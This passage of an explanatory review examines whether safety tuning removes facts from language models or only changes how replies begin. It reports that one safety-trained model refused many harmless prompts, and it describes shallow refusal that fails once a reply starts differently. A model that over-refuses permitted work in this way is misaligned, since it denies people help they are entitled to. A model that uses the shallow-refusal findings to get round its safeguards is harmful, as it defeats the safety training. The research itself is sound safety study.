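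GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall a quarter to a third of all facts. When the models trained to think did so, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had missed. The smallest Gemma model failed mostly because it had never encoded the facts. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may encode and recall more.

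Obscure facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second.

Part of the overall gap comes from the definitions, since passing one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 99 per cent of facts and know only 66 per cent, even with no difference between storing and recalling. Results on questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, and the definitions don't explain why the gap is so much larger for obscure facts. But the size of the gap does depend on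 how many questions a model has to pass. By the full standard, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35 per cent of the facts it had encoded. The figure was about 17 per cent when only the two questions about the later name in the passage counted.

A correct completion could also come from inference. The passage about Love and Money names the other three members, the city and the year, and a model could use such details to work out a likely bassist without having stored the sentence. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit this by switching thinking off and selecting answers that were hard to guess. These steps make inference an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but they can't rule it out for a particular fact. The passage may also aid recall by supplying related facts.

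The high encoding rates are for facts from Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in pretraining text. Even its least-visited pages describe subjects that somebody thought worth an article. A model might be much less likely to encode a technical detail found in only a few specialist papers, so these rates do not show that a frontier model encodes 95 per cent of everything in its training text.

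### The reversal curse

The direction of a question clearly affected recall. A model may answer a question that follows the order of its training text but fail on the reverse question, as with Oasis and the Boardwalk club. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. When it answered without thinking first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts if the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 per cent if it reversed that order.

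Calderon and colleagues conclude that models that fail to link two names in the reverse direction had learned the association but failed to retrieve it. They tested this with the multiple-choice questions. If the models had learned the link in only one direction, a list of options shouldn't help much with reverse questions. But in this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

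The conclusion is plausible, but multiple choice makes it easier to answer correctly without knowing the fact. The question about Paterson's band mentions the former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options, so a model could eliminate that option without knowing anything about Paterson. A model may also choose the right band because its name and Paterson's often appear together. This was also an early concern about LAMA.

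For these models and facts, the direction of a question was a bigger obstacle than its wording. Rewording the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, whereas BERT is sensitive to small changes. However, the tests compared only two natural wordings of each question, and neither was misleading.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Writing out steps helps with mathematical problems, but it is more surprising that it also helps a model name a bassist, which takes only one step. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made correct answers more consistent in models trained to think. This would not be explained by a model producing more varied answers and being right more often by luck. Thinking made correct answers less consistent in the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only instructed to reason.

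In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what the extra text a model produces while thinking contributes. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking raised the chance that at least one answer was right, nearly doubling it in some cases. It helped no more with questions labelled as complex than with simple ones, which suggests that breaking a problem into steps was not the main benefit.

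Some of the gain came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original thinking. The repeated sentence carries no information about the question, but accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent. A single copy helped less. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers before it answers, and the model apparently uses some of those passes to retrieve the fact. Accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to fall.

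The content of the thinking contributed more than its length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted related facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking, while filler of similar length recovered much less.

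Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because it may make those facts up. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 per cent of final answers were correct when all the checked facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

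*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve their recall. A model that fails to recall a fact may therefore succeed after training that adds no new facts, or when it is allowed to reason for longer. A test that allows neither the training nor the longer reasoning will underestimate what the weights contain.

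### Missing answers without safety tuning

No developer trains a model to conceal the maker of a Volvo bus or the bassist of Love and Money. Models still fail to give such facts, so a missing answer alone does not show that safety tuning is the cause. Many of the failures in these studies were wrong answers, which look different from refusals, but a model trained to decline when it is unsure would give knowledge refusals to some of the same questions.

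Other parts of post-training may play a role. Gekhman and colleagues tested only assistant models, and Calderon and colleagues mention that learning new facts in post-training might interfere with using older ones. But Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of their smallest Qwen model already answered "yes" to nearly everything before any preference training or safety tuning.

Even if a model's weights contain a fact that it refuses to give, the model might not have recalled it anyway. When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 37 per cent of the facts it had encoded from the least-visited Wikipedia pages. If it failed equally often on equally obscure dangerous facts, it would have missed many of the answers that safety tuning appeared to block. To measure the effect of safety tuning, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions before and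 after tuning, and include harmless facts of similar obscurity as a baseline. Some developers do deliberately suppress facts, such as political ones, but establishing this requires the same kind of comparison.

Hidden states may also help distinguish a model that conceals a fact from one that lacks it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones. The method presents a question with candidate answers and uses the model's hidden states to identify which answer the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, it identified the correct answer with 70 to 87 per cent accuracy for facts the models held, compared with 28 to 40 per cent for facts they had never held and 25 per cent by chance. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer it held, but fell to the level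 of an unknown fact after unlearning removed it. The test needs access to the hidden states and a list of candidates that includes the right answer, so an outsider who has only a refusal from a commercial model can't run it.

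## The view that safety tuning changes only surface behaviour

Many researchers think that safety tuning barely affects what a model knows. In their view, a model learns to refuse as part of the assistant style it acquires in post-training, so a fact it refuses to give is still in the weights and only the way the reply begins has changed. They point to how little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant, and to measurements of where a safety-tuned model's predictions differ from its base model's.

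### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They applied it to abilities as well as knowledge, and to post-training in general, including safety tuning. If they were right, a small number of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens) without reinforcement learning. Most examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote about a fifth themselves. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65 per cent. LIMA also did better than a version of the same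 base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

A thousand examples can't contain the facts needed to answer 300 varied prompts, so most of those facts must have come from pretraining. This is the strongest part of the argument. The comparisons are weaker evidence about abilities, because people chose the reply they preferred, and a well-written reply can be wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, partly because scores on reasoning tests keep rising with more examples.

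Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse on the ten of these with malicious intent, replying safely to six, and was more likely to fail when the intent was only implied. So a handful of examples may teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but not to refuse them reliably.

### Thirteen parameters

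A second argument for the hypothesis is that developers can improve a model a great deal by changing very few numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They froze all the weights and added a small correction to them, controlled by 13 trainable numbers that take up 26 bytes. Everything else in the correction was fixed, including some random matrices.

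Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that imitates a worked solution has to absorb many details of its wording, most of them irrelevant. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt.

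Twenty-six bytes is too little to store the knowledge needed for arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. But it had already been through post-training, which makes this weaker evidence about base models, and it may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. For a second experiment, the same paper reports a GSM8K score of 88.2 per cent for the model before this training, a figure taken from other researchers, so part of the 15-point gain may depend on the prompt or scoring method. That would fit the hypothesis that training mostly supplies a format, but it makes the result less striking.

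### A prompt and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models without changing their weights. They put the same prompt, called URIAL, before every question. It contained general instructions and three example questions with well-written answers. On a test of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat, the assistant versions their developers had made by post-training.

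The researchers also checked how often a base model and its assistant version agree. They had the assistant write a reply, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, then recorded where it ranked the assistant's next token. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Across three pairs of models, 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three. These were often words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". In one reply, most of the tokens giving the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were also the base model's first choice.

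This is good evidence that the base model had learned most of the facts in the assistant's replies. But the percentages overstate how alike the two models are, because the base model always had the assistant's own text to continue, and many tokens, such as the end of a long name, are easy to predict from the text before them. A few changed tokens can also change a whole reply. If 6 per cent of the tokens in a 200-token reply fall outside the base model's top three, one of those 12 tokens may be the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal.

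### Task complexity

These arguments rely on counts of different things, namely training examples, changed weights and words in a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all three on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length.

A task, T, consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of a task at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program, P, that reaches that score:

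C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to contain everything it needs. A second version of the measure also gives the program a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the task is to name the capitals of 195 countries and the target score is 90 per cent. Without a model, the program has to include a list of about 175 capitals, which takes well over a thousand characters. With a model whose weights already store the capitals, the program needs only a line of code that puts each country into a sentence such as "The capital of … is". On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only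 a short program with one.

No general method can find the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. They counted the code and its data towards each program's length, but not standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium ones and added weights for the longest.

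The pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K with no help. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. For English-to-French translation, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

Getting the best score out of a pretrained model could take a much longer program:

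| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | School mathematics | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | Following instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | School mathematics | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

The last program is about as long as SmolLM3 itself, which has 3 billion weights at two bytes each. The program could contain a complete replacement for the model, so it is poor evidence that good performance was easy to reach from the pretrained weights.

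After post-training, the same models scored higher, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. SmolLM3 reached 82.8 per cent on the mathematics problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach. Both models' post-training included training data for these two tests, which probably explains some of the improvement.

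Safety tuning is supposed to make good performance on harmful tasks harder to get. The view that its effect is superficial implies that it adds very little to C(T_δ | θ) for such a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure any harmful tasks, though they suggest using their framework to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights.

Their results also don't show that a change is shallow just because it takes few bits to describe. A command of a few characters can erase an entire disk. When a short program is enough to produce good answers, this shows that the model already contained most of what it needed. Producing refusals with a short program shows only that refusing is easy to teach, and the facts may or may not still be in the model.

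### Where safety tuning changes predictions

The best-known evidence about safety tuning itself comes from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which described shallow safety alignment. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and assistant versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The Llama assistant began 96.1 per cent of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma assistant began 96.7 per cent of its refusals with "I am unable".

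The researchers then started the base models' replies with refusal phrases like these and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies were harmful. Without such a phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Other refusal phrases worked less well, but with each of them at most 16.4 per cent of replies were harmful.

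The base models had no safety tuning, but they had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining usually continues to decline. Developers could therefore make a model look about as safe as a safety-tuned one by changing only the first few tokens of its responses.

To see whether existing safety tuning worked this way, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions one token at a time, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position k in a reply, it is:

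D(k) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

Here P(v) is the probability that the safety-tuned model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it, given the same request and the same reply up to that point. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

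Suppose there are only two possibilities for the first token, a refusal opening and anything else, and safety tuning raises the probability of a refusal opening from 0.10 to 0.95. The divergence is:

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 2.0 nats

Now suppose that safety tuning moves the probability of some later token from 0.50 to 0.52:

0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats

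Three hundred changes of the second kind would add up to about 0.24 nats, roughly an eighth of the single change at the start.

Qi and colleagues ran the base and safety-tuned versions of each model on harmful answers written by another model, and measured how much the two versions' predictions diverged at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After that, the safety-tuned model predicted the rest of a harmful answer in much the same way as the base model.

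A model can pass a safety test after tuning that changes only how its replies start, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If safety tuning cuts the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 0.8 to 0.001, the whole reply becomes 800 times less likely, even if every later probability stays the same. Such a safeguard can fail once a reply has started in some other way.

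### Later evidence of shallow effects

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the shallow part of post-training from the rest. The researchers took Llama 2 base models and trained only the output layer, the final step that computes token probabilities, to imitate the predictions of the assistant version. They kept all the earlier layers fixed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

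| Version | Harmful replies | Mathematics problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Assistant model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

Averaged over two model sizes, the new output layer reproduced 58 per cent of the improvement in mathematics, 78 per cent of that in truthfulness, and all of that in safety.

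In one of the mathematics problems, the model had to find the total cost of some pastries. With the new output layer, it set out its work in steps, as the assistant did, and correctly calculated the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but it added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues concluded that post-training as a whole is not merely superficial, because an output layer can supply the format of a solution but not all of the reasoning.

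Their safety result supports the idea that refusals need only a shallow change, at least in Llama 2. But every question in the safety test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would also have scored zero. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no good reason to call only this kind of change superficial. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B for mathematics, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate compared with their others.

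Studies of newer models have found similar patterns. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its assistant version on harmful questions and listed the tokens whose probability had risen most on average. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and "assistant", and none of them carried a fact about the subject of a question. But the comparison used the assistant's own safe responses. If these were mostly refusals, they contained few harmful facts, so the list could not show whether the model had become less likely to state them.

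*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) reports that preference training for safety mostly changed the format of responses from Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text. Punctuation marks made up 56.1 per cent of the tokens whose probabilities changed most.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt. Over 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the two peaked within the first ten tokens of the reply and declined after the thirtieth. Both had the same weights, so the result shows where in the reply a safety instruction has the most effect, but doesn't show what safety tuning had changed. It suggests that the choice between answering and refusing usually comes early.

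*ShallowDefend* (October 2026), citing Qi and colleagues, still described current models as differing from their base models almost only in the first few tokens. Safety tuning commonly has this shallow effect, but developers can train for a deeper one. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a method that keeps the divergence on safety data high throughout the response.

### Why training mostly changes the opening

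Safety examples usually contain complete refusals, and the training loss covers every token in them, so it is not obvious why the effect of safety tuning should be strongest at the beginning of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the gradient, which determines how far and in what direction each training step moves the weights.

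Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the raw score of each token that comes next in a training example. The size of the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10, the push is 0.90. If the refusal continues "I cannot fulfill your" and the base model gives the next word, "request", a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. The model learns almost nothing from "request" because it would probably have written that word anyway.

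Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue a text in the way it began autoregressive consistency. In their idealised version, after some position in the reply, the base model always gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. They prove that at these later positions the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is smaller than:

C × √(2ε)

C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the raw scores. If ε is 0.01, the bound is about 0.14 × C, and if ε is 0.0001, it is about 0.014 × C. The more certain the base model is about the rest of a reply, the less a training step can change its predictions there.

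Because the first step hardly changes the later predictions, the model is still nearly certain about them, so the second step hardly changes them either. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to many steps and to DPO as well as supervised fine-tuning. Their proof requires the steps to be small, and the permitted size shrinks as the number of steps grows, so it covers only a limited amount of training.

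Real models are also much less certain than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The base models' average probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They point out that this is high for ordinary language, where a sentence can continue in many ways, and treat it as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

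At a probability of 0.5, though, the push on a token is 0.5, which is not negligible. The argument may still hold on average, because pushes from different examples can cancel out. If half of the refusals in the training data continue with "request" and half with "instructions", a model that already gives each word a probability of 0.5 gets no overall push towards either. Pushes on the first word of a refusal mostly don't cancel, because nearly all the safety examples push the model in the same direction.

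The argument is weakest for the tokens that carry facts. A base model may be almost certain about the grammar of a harmful answer but quite uncertain about a name or quantity in it. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals does not train the model directly on such tokens, because the refusals don't contain them. DPO may do so, because it also makes the rejected answers less likely, and these can include harmful facts. The theory gives little reason to expect the model's predictions for these tokens to stay the same.

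### Similar predictions and stored facts

There is strong evidence that post-training relies heavily on what a model learned in pretraining, but it is less clear that safety tuning leaves the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety and evaluation, concludes that studies of selected models are consistent with shallow alignment but do not establish that post-training affects only style.

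One difficulty is that KL divergence is measured at every token, while a fact may depend on just one. If safety tuning lowered the probability of the key word in an answer from 0.60 to 0.02, the model would almost never produce the fact, and the divergence at that word would be about 0.8 nats. But the key word comes at a different place in each answer. If only one answer in 50 has its key word at a given position, this change raises the average divergence there by just 0.016 nats. A graph of the averages could look almost flat even if the model could no longer state many of the facts.

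The harmfulness scores have a similar limitation. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each reply complied with a harmful instruction. This is a sensible way to test safety, but a reply can comply and still contain invented or useless details. GPT-4 rated 68.6 per cent of the Llama base model's replies as harmful, which does not mean that the model knew how to carry out that share of the tasks.

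Two models can also make similar predictions because neither has learned the fact. If a dangerous detail never appeared in the pretraining text, the base model and the safety-tuned model will both predict it poorly, and the divergence between their predictions there may be close to zero.

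## The view that safety tuning can reach deeper

Qi and colleagues found that safety tuning had a shallow effect in Llama 2 and Gemma, but the cause may be how developers trained those models. Lyu and colleagues explained that a complete refusal teaches a model little beyond the refusal's opening. If this is the cause, training that covers the middle of a harmful answer should have a deeper effect.

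*EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, gives some support to this argument. Its caution about claims that post-training affects only style also applies to claims about depth. Safety behaviour was found to be concentrated in the first few tokens in particular models and tests, which does not establish that all safety-tuned models share one shallow structure. Evidence of deeper effects calls for the same caution, because most of it comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

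### Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The main criticisms of the superficial alignment hypothesis concern abilities other than safety. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks such as mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. If post-training only selected a format, performance should level off after a small number of examples. Instead, it followed a power law:

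P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, going from 100 to 10,000 examples would multiply accuracy by 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. Accuracy keeps rising with more examples, but each one adds less than the one before.

The researchers also sorted the mistakes of Llama 3 models by type. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. Preference tests like LIMA's can miss this difference. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers to these problems in 84.4 per cent of comparisons between the two.

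Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on many other reasoning tests, which is more than a change of style. But Lambert also holds that post-training mostly draws out and strengthens behaviour already latent in the base model. A few thousand problems in reinforcement learning can achieve more than millions of worked solutions in supervised fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. One can therefore reject the word "superficial" and still believe that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

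One result from Raghavendra and colleagues fits this position. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Fine-tuning the model on multi-step questions that contained no information about these events raised its accuracy on direct questions about them from 8 to 32 per cent. The model must therefore have become better at using what it had already learned, or at guessing. When the researchers then supplied the missing facts, the fine-tuned model learned and used them better than the base model did, so post-training can also help a model acquire new knowledge.

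Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the dispute depends on the meaning of "knowledge" and "capabilities", because the original hypothesis never defined them. Critics assume that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best score after very little training. Stated in terms of task complexity, the hypothesis requires only that a short program can reach a high score, and a longer program may reach a higher one. The power law would then describe the trade-off between program length and score, and would not refute the hypothesis.

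The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short the program must be or how high the score, so they set no limit on either. Without limits, supporters can accept almost any amount of improvement from post-training without giving up the hypothesis.

Evidence about mathematics is also weak evidence about refusals, which Chen and colleagues could reproduce with a shallower change. The case for deeper safety tuning therefore needs experiments on safety tuning itself.

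### Training in order of difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO but presented the examples in order of difficulty. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B that had no working safety tuning. Each example contained a harmful request, a safe response and an unsafe one. To estimate its difficulty, the researchers first had the model answer the request, then compared this answer with the other two:

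m = cos(own answer, safe response) − cos(own answer, unsafe response)

Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.3 to the unsafe one, m is 0.5 and the example is easy. If the similarities are reversed, m is −0.5 and the example is hard. The researchers divided the examples into three stages, from easy to hard, and gradually added the harder ones within each stage.

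They also changed the reference model, the copy from which DPO measures how far the model has moved. Standard DPO keeps the same reference throughout, and its push on an example weakens as the model learns to separate the two responses. The push is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Δ measures how much the gap between the log probabilities of the safe and unsafe responses has grown relative to the reference model. In this study, β was 0.1. The expression starts at 0.5, when Δ is zero, and falls to about 0.018 when Δ reaches 40, so the model has almost stopped learning from that example. After each stage, Kumar and colleagues made the newly trained model the reference, which reset Δ to zero and restored the training signal to its initial strength.

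To see how far into a response the effect reached, they measured the suppression of each token in 200 unsafe responses that they had kept out of training:

s(t) = ln P_before(t) − ln P_after(t)

Suppression at position t is ln(P_before(t) / P_after(t)), where P_before(t) and P_after(t) are the probabilities that the model gives to the token at that position before and after safety tuning. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. A typical token therefore became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

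Even the lower figure is hard to explain if safety tuning affects only the opening of a response. The effect probably goes deeper because DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning on refusals, also trains on the unsafe responses. How deep it goes therefore seems to depend on the training method, at least for responses similar to those in the training data.

The curriculum also improved behaviour on three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data. On average, the models responded harmfully to about 85 per cent of these requests before safety tuning, 23.5 per cent after standard DPO and 9.9 per cent after the curriculum. Compared with standard DPO, the curriculum changed scores by at most about 3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. This comparison would not reveal a loss of ability that both methods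 caused. The models almost never refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### Training models to reason about safety

Developers of reasoning models can train the thinking as well as the answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAVeR²* with four DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on a small set of examples of responses that assessed a harmful request, explained what was wrong with it, refused it and offered a safe alternative. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring whether the reasoning recognised the danger, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content and agreed with each other, and whether the answer was useful.

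To protect ordinary reasoning, they mixed in problems from mathematics, coding and other subjects, and adjusted the training steps. Suppose that g_s is the gradient for safety and g_r is the gradient for reasoning. If the two conflict, so that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with:

g = g_s − ((g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²) g_r

For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The correction removes the part of the safety update that would have harmed reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because a step large enough to be useful can still have side effects.

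Sun and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. The change from tuning was therefore both deep and fairly specific to safety.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on tests of ordinary ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. One coding score fell further, from 39.8 to 33.7. The largest model already gave safe final answers 94.6 per cent of the time, and this rose to 98.8 per cent. The reasoning before those answers changed more, with the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rising from 38 to 73 per cent. That model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

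The clearest drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter version with the high safety scores refused 47.7 per cent of harmless prompts from tests of excessive refusal, compared with 4.7 per cent before training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3 per cent, while the average score on two of the safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. Tests of mathematics and coding would not detect the increase in refusals, because their questions don't resemble harmful requests.

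The sustained divergence may partly reflect a change in how the model writes. A model that has learned to write a long safety assessment will predict different tokens throughout it, whether or not its knowledge of the subject has changed. The training also rewards the model for recognising what makes a request dangerous, which requires some knowledge of the danger.

### Recognising harm late in a response

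Qi and colleagues tried to deepen safety tuning more directly by training models to return to refusing partway through a harmful response. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that this helped early in a response but that the effect faded as the harmful text grew longer. They then examined whether the model's hidden states still distinguished harmful from harmless text by then.

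The researchers collected 30,000 conversations for training, a third of them harmful, and recorded hidden states every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each response. A probe was more accurate when they temporarily inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and used the hidden state there, rather than at the latest token in the response. With the marker, its accuracy was above 99.5 per cent across several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. On separate tests, the probe still identified nearly all harmful responses up to 2,500 tokens in.

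A second experiment suggests that models can use this information. When the researchers inserted the same marker and let the models continue for a few tokens without a probe, most models with strong safety tuning refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even deep into a harmful response.

Neither method changes the weights, so the main risk to ordinary use is wrongly stopping harmless responses. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe wrongly flagged between 0 and 1.8 per cent of responses on seven standard tests, and 0.4 per cent on a test of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

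Zhang and colleagues interpret the signal as an innate form of safety that ordinary generation doesn't use. But the probe also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek model that was much less likely to refuse when the researchers inserted the marker. A model needs some representation of what a text is about to continue it, so a base model might also distinguish harmful from harmless text. The experiment shows that the information needed for a late refusal is available, but it doesn't show that safety tuning put it there. The experiment also shows that a model can recognise a response as harmful and still have the knowledge to continue it.

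### Safety judgments in pretraining

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced safety training during pretraining. They divided documents into short segments and used a small classifier to judge each one. After each segment they inserted the judgment, "Safe" or "Unsafe". If the segment was unsafe, they also added a category of harm and a token that ends the text. The model therefore learned to judge what it had just written and to stop if it judged the text unsafe. They then used the same format in supervised fine-tuning.

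Li and colleagues' main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with a model that encountered safety judgments only in post-training. The main model detected 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 per cent for the comparison model. It also raised slightly more false alarms, as 94.9 per cent of its "unsafe" judgments were correct, compared with 97.8 per cent. It was better at resisting attempts to get past its refusals, and this advantage held in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They report that the method preserved general ability, but much of the protection disappeared when outsiders controlled both further training and how the model ran.

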